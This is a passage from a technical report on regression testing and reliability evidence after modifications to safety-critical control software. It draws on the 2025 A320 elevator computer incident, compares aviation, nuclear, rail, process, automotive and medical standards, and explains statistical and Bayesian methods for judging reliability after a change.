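On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. These computers turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

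AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes the report by JetBlue's technicians, who replaced the suspect computer and found that the system passed its check. It also quotes the notice that Airbus sent to airlines four weeks later. Airbus had found that one model of the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, allowing only a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. Airbus specified version L103+ as the replacement.

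About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report, said roughly two-thirds of them could return to the earlier software in about two hours. But hundreds of others might need new hardware.

These facts show that Airbus and EASA considered L104 unsafe and the earlier version acceptable. The cause of the JetBlue incident is less certain. The NTSB's account describes the software design as "a possible contributing factor" and the investigation as ongoing. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* dates the agency's preliminary report to January 29, 2026. Investigators had also sent other components to their manufacturers for examination.

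Why testing missed the vulnerability is not publicly established either. Solar radiation can corrupt data in a computer, so tests on undisturbed hardware could give the same results for L104 and the earlier version. L104 might have lost a check for corrupted data that the earlier version contained, or the check might have been there but failed during a handover between computers. There may also have been no requirement to test for this kind of disturbance. These explanations are guesses, and they would point to different weaknesses in the testing.

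Thales, which makes the computer, told reporters that the device met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software, according to Reporter.gr. Even if Thales is right, the specifications may have been inadequate, or the new software may not have been properly tested against them.

### What better regression testing would have caught

The table sorts the cases by the main gap in testing. It lists the two changes at Clapham Junction separately because their testing had different gaps.

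| Change | Main gap | Would repeating the old tests have been enough? | What could have found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham rewiring | Required test never performed | No, while the loose wire stayed clear | A wire count |
| Clapham relay replacement | Changed surroundings | Yes, if they included this signal with the added section occupied | A functional test of nearby circuits |
| 777 software, version -04 | Untested combination | No | Two accelerometer failures with a restart between them |
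| CrowdStrike rules | Untested value, which made a poor test set inadequate | No | Running the new rules on a test computer |
| A320 software, L104 | Not established | Not known | Not known |

The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example of a failure that better regression testing would have prevented. Testing the new rules would have been quick, and the computer would have crashed, making the fault obvious. The relay replacement at Clapham is nearly as clear an example, though the engineers would have had to test a signal that the job was not supposed to affect.

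The 777's engineers needed to add a test for the sequence of failures, either by thinking of the sequence or by working through a list of possible ones. Rerunning more of the old tests would not have helped. The testing of Turkey Point's sequencers had a similar gap, since nobody had tried a real emergency signal during every step of the self-test.

The first Clapham change needed an inspection more than a regression test. British Rail's instructions already included a suitable check, so a better method of selecting tests would have made no difference unless someone also made sure that people carried out the checks.

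Specification was the largest category in HSE's study, but none of these four cases is mainly about a wrong requirement. The 777 comes closest, because its test requirements left out the sequence that failed. As a sample of control-system failures, the four cases therefore make testing look more important relative to specification than HSE's figures suggest.

These cases also cannot show how often partial testing is enough, because they are all failures. The FDA's count has the same limitation, since the FDA does not give the number of software changes behind its 192 recalls. If there were 2,000 changes, nearly 10% led to a recall, but if there were two million, only about 0.01% did. Estimating the rate would require following a group of changes, including those that caused no trouble, long enough for hidden faults to have a chance to appear. Version -04 of the 777 software and its successors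 would have counted as successes for more than six years.

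## What standards and regulators require after a modification

All the main safety standards require engineers to do an impact analysis to work out what a modification can affect, but hardly any require them to repeat every test. Engineers use this analysis to decide how much to retest, and the rules differ mainly in how closely someone else must check that decision.

The requirements also differ in legal force. US nuclear regulations are law. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) is not mandatory. It describes one acceptable way to show that aircraft software meets the regulations, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes voluntary standards, but these can also carry legal weight. According to Ladkin's *An Overview of IEC 61508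 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008), English law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so.

Most of the standards are stricter for systems whose failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 protection function should fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than one in 10,000. DO-178C, the current aviation document, has software levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. ISO 26262 has four levels for vehicles, and D is the strictest.

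### The rules compared

The table compares the rules on four questions. An assessor is someone who judges whether the evidence meets the standard.

| Rules | Impact analysis required? | What to retest | Who must be independent | When to validate the whole system again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (general) | Yes | Changed modules, and affected ones too, especially from SIL 2 up | The assessor: another person at SIL 1, a separate organization at SIL 4 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but with an alternative |
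| IEC 61511 (process plants) | Yes | Every safety function that the change affects | At least one senior member of the assessment team | No fixed trigger |
| DO-178C with FAA guidance (aircraft) | Yes | Changed and affected software | At the higher levels, whoever verifies many of the items | No fixed trigger |
| ISO 26262 (vehicles) | Yes | Whatever the regression strategy specifies | The assessor, from another department or organization at level D | No fixed trigger |
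| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Yes | Anything whose verification the change has invalidated, plus tests for side effects | No general rule | Outside its scope |
| FDA validation guidance (medical devices) | Yes | The change, and unchanged parts that it could harm | Independent review preferred, especially at high risk | After any change, the developer re-establishes that the software is valid, but not necessarily by a full retest |
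| EN 50716 (railways) | Yes | Work from the affected stage of development onward | The assessor, with some separation of roles inside the project | No fixed trigger |
| 10 CFR 50 Appendix B and IEEE 1012 (US nuclear) | Yes, under IEEE 1012 | Whatever is needed to show satisfactory service | Design checkers; at IEEE 1012's strictest level, the whole verification team | No fixed trigger |
| IEC 60880 (nuclear software) | Yes | All or part of the original verification and validation | The verification team | When the impact analysis calls for it |

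The standards use different vocabulary. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, compares their definitions. In the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, a "change" happens during the life of a product, while a "modification" creates a new product from an existing one. IEC 61508 defines "impact analysis" but not "change" or "modification". A supplier that sells the same controller to a carmaker and a chemical plant may therefore have to describe the same work in two ways.

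Derbyshire explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for process plants. Its second edition, from 2016, added a step to the management of change. A plant cannot begin modifying a safety system until an assessment team has examined the proposal, and the team must include a senior person from outside the design team. Because the assessors see the proposal before work begins, they can point out tests missing from the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting the finished work.

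Under 10 CFR 50.59, one of several rules that apply to US nuclear plants, a plant can make some changes without getting NRC approval first. It needs a licence amendment if a change alters its technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. Many trip settings are in the technical specifications, so even a small change to one may need an amendment.

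That rule covers permission and does not specify which tests to run. Appendix B to 10 CFR 50 covers testing only in general terms. Its design control criterion requires controls on a design change commensurate with those on the original design, and a check by someone other than the original designer. Its test control criterion requires the plant to identify and perform all the tests needed to show that equipment will work in service. The NRC's 1996 letter more specifically called for full functional testing of modified safety logic.

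IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, requires engineers to assess each change and repeat the tasks it affects. At the standard's strictest level, the verification team has its own technical staff, management and budget. Many countries outside the US use IEC 60880 for the software that performs a nuclear plant's most important safety functions.

### How IEC 61508 scales the work

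IEC 61508 requires an authorized request before anyone starts modifying released software. The request must describe the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. If the modification affects safety, engineers must return to an appropriate stage of development and repeat the stages that follow. The next table gives the main measures from IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's first edition.

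| Measure after a modification | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify changed modules again | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify affected modules again | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
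| Validate the complete system again | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Engineers who leave out a "highly recommended" measure have to give their reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree.

The edition in force is still IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Under its version of the table, engineers can either validate the complete system again or carry out "regression validation". A team may therefore be able to comply even at SIL 4 by repeating a selected set of tests. Assessors may expect more. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, lists both complete revalidation and regression testing as things a company's modification process should cover, whatever the SIL.

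The guide also quotes three levels of rigour from an annex to the standard. The lowest has few or no objective criteria for accepting a result, and the annex's example is "black-box testing based on judgement". The middle level uses measurable criteria such as coverage, and the highest uses systematic reasoning such as formal proof. For SIL 1 and 2, the annex suggests the lowest level as a minimum, so a team at those levels can decide it has done enough regression testing without meeting any coverage target.

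### One small change under two sets of rules

Suppose a small gas turbine shuts down when its exhaust goes above 650°C, and also when it spins too fast. Brief bursts of heat during starts keep causing needless shutdowns. The manufacturer raises the temperature setting to 670°C and adds an inhibit that blocks the temperature trip for the first 40 seconds of a start. The trip should now work like this:

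trip = (hot and not starting) or too fast

But the programmer puts the inhibit after the point where the two trips join:

trip = (hot or too fast) and not starting

If the turbine overspeeds during a start, the controller will no longer shut it down.

One version of the turbine drives a pump in a chemical plant, and the manufacturer develops its controller under IEC 61508 at SIL 2. The work goes like this:

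1. A manager authorizes a request that describes the new setting and the inhibit, the needless shutdowns, and the danger of overheating.
2. Engineers analyse the impact. They decide whether they need a new hazard analysis and which stage to return to. Here they should go back to the requirements, because blades that can survive 650°C may not survive 670°C.
3. They write a plan that names the staff, specifies the change in detail and sets out how much to retest. It has to cover every site that uses the software.
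4. They change the program and test the changed module. At 675°C, the turbine should keep running 20 seconds into a start but shut down a minute later. If the exhaust is still at 675°C when the 40 seconds run out, the turbine should shut down then.
5. They test the affected modules. The overspeed trip is one of them, because the inhibit now sits in its path. But a test at normal running speed would pass, so they have to test it during a start.
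6. They validate the complete system again or, more likely at SIL 2, justify a smaller set of tests.
7. They record the results and the software version, and an independent person or department assesses the work.

The other version of the turbine sits in an airliner's tail and supplies electricity and compressed air. Its software is at Level B, the second strictest, and the FAA originally approved it under the older DO-178B. Now the steps are:

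1. Engineers review how the software has performed in service. They make plans to resolve any safety problems and correct known weaknesses in their development process before they modify anything.
2. They choose which version of the rules to follow. They can stay with DO-178B if they have maintained the original plans and tools and do not intend to claim compliance with DO-178C.
3. They analyse the impact of the change. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) suggests considering changes to tools, processors, settings, interfaces, requirements and code, including any code that the change affects without altering it.
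4. They classify the change as major or minor, which determines how closely the FAA gets involved. This one alters a safety requirement, so it is probably major.
5. They update the requirements, write new tests from them, choose old tests to repeat and measure coverage. For many of the items, someone other than the developer has to do the checking.
6. They summarize the impact analysis in one of the documents that they submit to the FAA.

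Both sets of rules are good at making engineers reconsider the 670°C limit, which testing against the specification would never do. But they may not expose the misplaced inhibit, because the engineers will test the overspeed trip during a start only if somebody notices in the impact analysis that the inhibit can block it.

Coverage might not reveal the fault either. Level B requires decision coverage, and the faulty expression meets that with one test in which the turbine trips and one in which it does not. Even MC/DC, which Level A requires, needs only four tests:

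| Hot | Too fast | Starting | Faulty program | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keeps running | Keep running |
| Yes | No | No | Trips | Trip |
| No | Yes | No | Trips | Trip |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keeps running | Keep running |

These tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and the faulty program passes all of them. It fails only when the turbine is starting and spinning too fast, which is true in two of the eight possible combinations of conditions. A requirement that the overspeed trip must work at all times, tested in every operating mode, would expose the fault, but someone has to think to write that requirement.

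### When engineers can leave tests out

IEC 61511 has one of the clearest rules on partial retesting. By default, a change to a plant's application program requires full validation and a proof test of every affected safety function. Engineers can do less if they review the change properly and their partial tests show that they designed and implemented it correctly. IEC (2020), a guide to the second edition, lists proof testing after repair and change among the subjects that the edition revised.

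The usual justification for limiting retesting of aircraft software is that part of it is unaffected and already approved. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) defined software as unaffected if it had not changed and the change could not influence it through control flow, data flow, memory use or timing. Some legacy software had not changed but could still be affected. Engineers did not always have to measure structural coverage inside it again, but they had to test its connections to other components and the functions that the change could affect.

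The order also allowed applicants to cite a good service record as further evidence against hidden errors. A good record is weak evidence for functions that are rarely needed, as the Boeing 777's accelerometer fault showed.

According to the section *Software Validation After a Change* in the FDA's 2002 guidance for medical devices, after any change to the software, however small, the developer has to re-establish that it is valid. The developer does this by analysing the change's effect on the entire system, then running enough regression tests to show that the change has not harmed "unchanged but vulnerable" parts. The guidance does not specify how many tests are enough.

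ISO 26262 requires engineers to define a regression strategy, which can specify full or partial retesting. They can write it before anyone proposes a particular change, so it may help them resist later pressure to justify skipping tests.

Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project* recommends that users of the company's safety controllers first test the full application, including every sensor and actuator involved in each safety function. After a modification, users do an impact analysis and then consult a report that identifies which safety elements have changed. They can skip revalidating unchanged elements if their validation plan does not require it.

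That is reasonable if the impact analysis is good. But listing the changed elements is much easier than listing the affected ones, and a team in a hurry might treat the two lists as the same. The turbine's overspeed sensor and the code that compares its reading with the limit are unchanged, so such a team would probably not retest the overspeed trip.

### What has changed recently

The third edition of IEC 61508-3, which is close to publication, adds requirements on regression testing and clarifies those on formal methods. Voting closed on November 13, 2026, but the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The new requirements could leave engineers less choice than the 2010 edition does, though the entry does not describe them in detail.

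In the nuclear field, the third edition of IEC 61513 (IEC, 2026) replaces the 2011 edition. It covers whole control and safety systems and applies to new plants and to upgrades at existing ones. In the US, a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale. This report describes the long-standing text of 10 CFR 50.59 and Appendix B, so plants need to check whether the revision has changed it.

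The railway standard EN 50716 came out in 2023 to replace both EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and a separate standard for software on trains. The transition period from the old standards was due to end in late 2026. ISO 26262 dates from 2018 and IEC 62304 from 2006, with an amendment in 2015. New editions of both have been in preparation.

The FDA's 2002 guidance still covers the software in medical devices, but in 2025 the agency replaced the part about software that manufacturers use in production and quality control. Since February 2026, the FDA's regulation on manufacturers' quality systems has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485.

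In aviation, the FAA's guidance on impact analysis has become less detailed. Order 8110.49 named ten kinds of analysis, including memory, timing and data flow. It also gave figures to help engineers recognize changes that could harm safety, such as one that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time to spare. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the order and deleted the impact analysis chapter along with eleven others, on the grounds that newer circulars covered their subjects or that the agency had removed them. The nearest replacement for the mandatory-sounding detail is a short list in a circular that the FAA describes as best practices, not guidance.

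The FAA harmonized its main 2017 circular as far as practicable with EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, so manufacturers face similar rules in Europe. The US trade association AIA (2022) points out that manufacturers increasingly also have to consider cybersecurity when they assess a change to an aircraft.

### Does following the rules make modified logic safe?

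Defenders of graded retesting argue that effort should match risk. Under the FAA's old order, an impact analysis could be brief for a simple change to less critical software but might need to be detailed for a complex, highly critical system. *Evaluating Commercial Digital Equipment for High Integrity Applications* (Fink and Betlack, 1997) similarly advised power companies to evaluate digital equipment according to its importance for safety and plant economics. Its advice does not extend to skipping the difficult parts, and according to its summary, most problems arise because people treat digital devices as "black boxes" without understanding how they work.

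Stricter rules can also discourage useful modifications. Hunton, England and colleagues (2020), in *Vendor-Independent Design Requirements for a Boiling Water Reactor Safety System Upgrade*, report that US nuclear companies were still reluctant to replace their main safety systems even after the NRC streamlined licensing, because they saw a regulatory risk in going first. Meanwhile, parts for the old systems were getting harder to find, and fewer people knew how to maintain them. The paper is about licensing, not how much to retest, but a rule requiring complete revalidation after every change would probably add to the reluctance.

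Regulators also have good reason to examine how engineers work as well as the test results, because tests nearly always cover only a sample of possible cases. According to a report on nuclear software from the UK regulator ONR, it is widely accepted that a safety assessment must cover more than verification and testing of the finished code.

Critics say the standards require an impact analysis without explaining how to do a good one. Myklebust and colleagues note that the IEC has published separate standards for fault trees, failure mode analysis and several other techniques, but none for impact analysis. They see an advantage in this because developers and assessors can agree on what each case needs. But the lack of a standard leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark", and some products have reached the market months or even years late because of an inadequate analysis.

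Myklebust and colleagues propose a more specific method. Engineers first use traceability records, which link each requirement to its code, tests and earlier safety analyses, to find everything that has to change. They then assess the risks of the change and plan the tests, with help from people who know the code, the tests and the users' needs. Myklebust and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without good traceability records.

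The guide from The 61508 Association gives assessors nine things to check about an impact analysis, such as whether it identifies the code that will change and whether they can trace it to a change request. The checks don't cover whether the list of affected parts is complete. The accompanying advice does call for identifying affected areas, and a good assessor would ask about them. But the turbine's engineers could pass all nine checks with an analysis that overlooked the overspeed trip.

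Ladkin criticizes more basic parts of IEC 61508. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and bases tolerable risk on the "current values of society", but does not specify whose values count or how to determine them. Companies must also be able to show that they divided their work exactly as the standard's life cycle does, or an assessor may decide that they did not follow it. Ladkin still thinks one agreed life cycle is important, because auditors can then check that no necessary activity was left out.

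Little evidence also shows that the recommended techniques achieve the reliability that each SIL calls for. IEC ranked "highly recommended" techniques as more effective than "recommended" ones, other things being equal, but the tables contain no measurements of how many faults each technique prevents or finds. According to a note in the same draft, selecting techniques from the tables "does not guarantee by itself" the required integrity. A team could therefore use every technique recommended for SIL 3 and still not know whether its software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that developers make explicit claims about how dependable their software is and support them with evidence, since following a prescribed process is not enough.

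Better evidence would be hard to collect. Dangerous failures are rare, and no company builds the same protection system with and without a standard to compare the results. Aviation has a very good safety record under DO-178C and its predecessors, but experienced engineers, cautious designs and backup systems probably explain part of that record. The lack of proof is a good reason to doubt the precise reliability figures, but it does not show that the techniques are useless.

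The critics have the better argument about adequacy, but this does not mean engineers should always repeat more tests. For example, rerunning all the old tests would not have exposed the 777 fault.

A more useful rule would require engineers to list every safety function they don't plan to retest and explain why the modification cannot affect it, and would require an independent person to challenge each explanation. The turbine's engineers would have had to explain why an inhibit on the shutdown signal could not block the overspeed trip. This would usually cost much less than revalidating the whole system, but it would still depend on the reviewer knowing the logic well enough to spot a bad explanation.

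## How much reliability evidence survives a change

Engineers can check statistically whether a system meets a reliability target by giving it a random sample of the demands it will face in use and counting the failures. SIL 4, for example, requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. If engineers modify the system after the test, they have to decide how much the results still count as evidence of its reliability.

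### From successful tests to a failure probability

Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands. The chance that it handles *N* independent demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *N* is large enough to make that chance *a* or less, then *N* successes rule out a failure probability of *p* or higher with confidence 1 − *a*. Solving for *N* gives:

N ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of passing 4,603 demands in a row. Engineers who see 4,603 successes in a row can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The probability that this claim is true also depends on what they knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 99%.

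| Failure probability to rule out | Confidence | Successes needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 4,605,168 | 9 years |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

The calculation is valid only if the tests are representative of real demands, their outcomes are independent, the oracle is perfect and the system stays the same.

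Representative tests have to include each kind of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in use, as *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out. Suppose the pressure in a boiler usually rises slowly, but one demand in 200 is a sudden jump. A random sample of 4,603 demands would include about 23 jumps. If the testers tried only slow rises, a controller that failed on every jump could pass all 4,603 tests.

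Test outcomes are not independent if one success makes the next more likely. A system slightly worse than its target might then pass a long series of tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor has to consider this possibility. Söhnlein and Saglietti address this problem in the operating records of an automatic gear control system by looking for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on what happened before.

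A perfect oracle reports every failure and raises no false alarms. Operating records often miss failures or report false ones, or don't show whether the system missed a real danger or acted needlessly. Salako and Muhammad (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026) show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

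### A statistical test of a reactor control system

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes tests done for the NRC on a digital system that controls and protects an experimental loop in Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. The researchers began with the reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and how likely each one is. They sampled combinations that would require a trip and simulated the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows. A test computer then fed these signals to the control system and recorded when it tripped.

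None of the 10,000 test cases triggered a logic defect or a random hardware failure. The researchers could not reproduce one apparent failure and attributed it to the test equipment. A few trips came early or late, probably because the modules that convert analog signals were slightly inaccurate.

By the formula, 10,000 successes give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 2,170 demands. Counting the apparent failure as real would raise that limit to about one in 1,500. The researchers had a specific explanation for the apparent failure, but the unrepeatable pump failure at Turkey Point shows that such explanations need strong evidence.

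The result also depends on the risk model. Chu and colleagues note that different accidents can challenge different parts of a protection system's logic, so its failure probability may depend on the accident. If the model omits a kind of accident or greatly underestimates its frequency, the tests will omit or underrepresent it too.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that some software must be more reliable than testing could ever demonstrate. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that gaining enough confidence from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing.

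A long record of success supports only a limited forecast. If an assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed after *k* successes is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). After a million successes, the chance that the next million demands all succeed is only about 50%.

Faster testing only partly solves the problem. At the speed of the emulator that Lee and colleagues used on the Korean trip function, 4.6 billion tests would take about three weeks. But to claim a failure rate of one in a billion demands, engineers would also have to show that mistakes in the emulator, the oracle and the choice of demands don't hide failures at that rate. Targets of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 are much more realistic, and are enough for many protection functions.

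### Starting again or keeping the old results

Suppose a boiler's controller passes 4,603 representative demands, and engineers then change it to average eight pressure readings, which delays the shutdown after a sudden jump in pressure. If the delay is too long, the new version might fail on one demand in 200. The old results can't reveal this fault because they came from the version without averaging, and a test of 100 new random demands would have a 61% chance of missing it.

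One response to a change is to discard the old results. IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict because small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do. Discarding the old results can also waste a lot of evidence, because a system may have years of safe operation and the tests before its next release will usually provide much less evidence.

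Keeping all the old results would be just as hard to defend. On the Boeing 777, other functions in an earlier software version suppressed an accelerometer error, which a later revision exposed. Keeping the old results would have credited that revision with the earlier version's good record.

Starting again can even be the less cautious choice if engineers have repaired the system after a failed test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright. In the example, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total with one failure if the assessor assumes that the repair made no difference. If the failure came on demand 1,000, starting again would require 4,602 more demands,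 while counting the failure would require 8,229 more.

### When engineers think the new version is better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how an assessor can use some of the evidence about the old version. Before testing the new version, the assessor states how reliable the old version probably is and how likely the new version is to be at least as reliable.

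Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution, which here means a probability for every combination of old and new failure probabilities. Few assessors could justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference instead takes every prior distribution that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, updates each one with the test results, and uses the least favourable answer.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old version fails on one demand in 1,000 and is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the new version fails on every demand. Its expected failure probability before testing is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten. A few successful tests are enough to rule out a version that always fails, but ruling out one that is only slightly worse than the old version takes many more.

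In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a full distribution for the old version's failure probability, with an average of about one in 1,000. The middle columns of the table show the new version's worst-case average failure probability after it passes a number of tests. The last column applies the zero-failure formula to the new tests alone. All figures are failures per 10,000 demands.

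| New tests, all passed | 90% sure the new version is no worse | Certain that it is no worse | New tests alone, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.45 | 5.00 | 45.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 4.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The last column is a confidence bound rather than an average, so the comparison is rough. The old evidence helps a great deal when there are only 1,000 new tests. But an assessor who is 90% sure needs 100,000 tests to reach a figure of 1.14, while the formula gives the same figure after 40,394 tests without the old evidence.

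Further tests would hardly help this assessor, because the 90% column can never fall below 0.86. The assessor gave the old version only a 10% chance of being better than 0.86. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the change applies to exactly the cases where the old version was better than 0.86, so the new version never is.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain the new version is no worse. In the example, this shortcut would give an estimate of 0.09 failures per 10,000 demands after 100,000 tests, about a third of the conservative figure. The new version might improve on a poor old version but still fail occasionally, and tests take longer to rule out rare failures than frequent ones.

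### How doubt about the change limits the claim

Old evidence is more useful if the assessor would be equally confident in the change however good the old version was. For example, engineers might add an independent monitor that can also trip the reactor. Barring a design mistake, the new system should miss a trip only when the old one would have missed it too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derived a formula for this situation when the old version has an unlimited record without failures:

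confidence = c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here *c* is the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm, *n* is the number of successful tests of the new version, and *p* is the failure probability that the new version must not exceed. The developers aim for a stricter goal, *g*, and the assessor has some confidence that each version meets it.

With no new tests, the result is *c*. An assessor who is 95% sure that the change did no harm can therefore be at most 95% sure that the new version meets its target, however long the old one ran without failing. If the target is one failure in 10,000 demands and the goal is one in 100,000, raising that confidence to 99% would take about 18,300 successful tests, compared with 46,050 when starting again.

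Under weaker assumptions, more successful operation of the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues found this when the assessor was confident in general that the new version was no worse, but not for every possible level of the old version's reliability. As the old version starts to look nearly perfect, "no worse" becomes harder to achieve, and the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out the possibility that the change made an excellent system worse. The researchers expect readers to find this worst case unreasonable, and advise assessors who get such a result to check whether they have left out relevant knowledge.

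Choosing *c* is the hardest part. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had given a number for it, and they picked the values in their examples arbitrarily. For bug fixes, they suggested 50% as a cautious value, since repairs are more likely to help than to harm. But with *c* at 50%, the formula above requires about 51,000 new tests, so the old evidence doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Records of how often similar changes caused harm would help, but the FDA's recall figures don't provide that rate.

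Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, found that the value of operational evidence from before a change depends on how strongly analysis shows that the change did not make the system less safe. This evidence helps most while there is little experience with the new version. A good impact analysis can therefore reduce the amount of statistical testing as well as guide the choice of regression tests.

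The same mathematics applies when engineers move an unchanged system to a new environment that they think is no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 and wrongly believed that its new environment was no more demanding.

### Why a regression suite does not give a failure probability

A company can use its number of successful regression tests in the zero-failure formula only if the tests match how often each state occurs in operation. Lee and colleagues chose the 706 million tests of the Korean trip function to cover every state in which the program should trip, without matching those frequencies. The formula would give a failure probability below seven in a billion, but the tests do not justify that figure. They support an argument based on covering all of those states, which does not depend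 on frequencies.

Engineers usually choose regression tests that check a requirement, lie close to a setpoint or once revealed a fault. Such tests are good at finding mistakes, but the share of them that pass does not estimate the share of real demands that the system will handle. This is true even when coverage is high, because coverage doesn't measure how often real demands use each element of the logic.

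Deliberately difficult tests can sometimes support a cautious reliability estimate. Salako and colleagues describe tests that include the more failure-prone kinds of demand more often than they occur in service. If the tests within each kind are still representative, the system should fail at least as often in testing as in service. But engineers have to know which kinds are more failure-prone. The engineers who misplaced the turbine's inhibit would have had no reason to include extra overspeeds during a start.

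Repeating a regression suite provides less evidence of reliability than running the same number of different tests. Running the same 500 tests on ten releases produces 5,000 results but covers only 500 different demands. Developers will also have repaired any faults that those tests revealed, so the program will probably do better on those demands than on untested ones. To estimate the failure probability after a modification, engineers need a new random sample of demands as well as the regression tests.

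## Exhaustive testing, model checking and comparison of versions

Regression tests and random demands both leave some cases untried. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by testing every case, by proving that a model of the logic always meets a requirement, or by proving that a new version behaves like the old one. These checks are complete only for the device, model or pair of programs examined, so engineers still have to show that the result applies to the equipment in the plant.

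### Testing every case

One design mistake can disable every redundant channel at once, as it could have at Turkey Point. Companies applying for NRC approval have to deal with this danger, known as common-cause failure, for example by adding a backup of a different design. Under NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which is guidance for the agency's reviewers, a company can rule out such a failure if it has tested the system completely. The tests must include:

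- every combination of inputs, and every possible sequence of inputs
- for analog inputs, every combination over the whole operating range, plus defined readings above and below it
- every path through the logic
- every transition between modes of operation

Testers must determine the correct outputs beforehand and check every output in every test case. The system they test must also accurately represent the one the plant will install.

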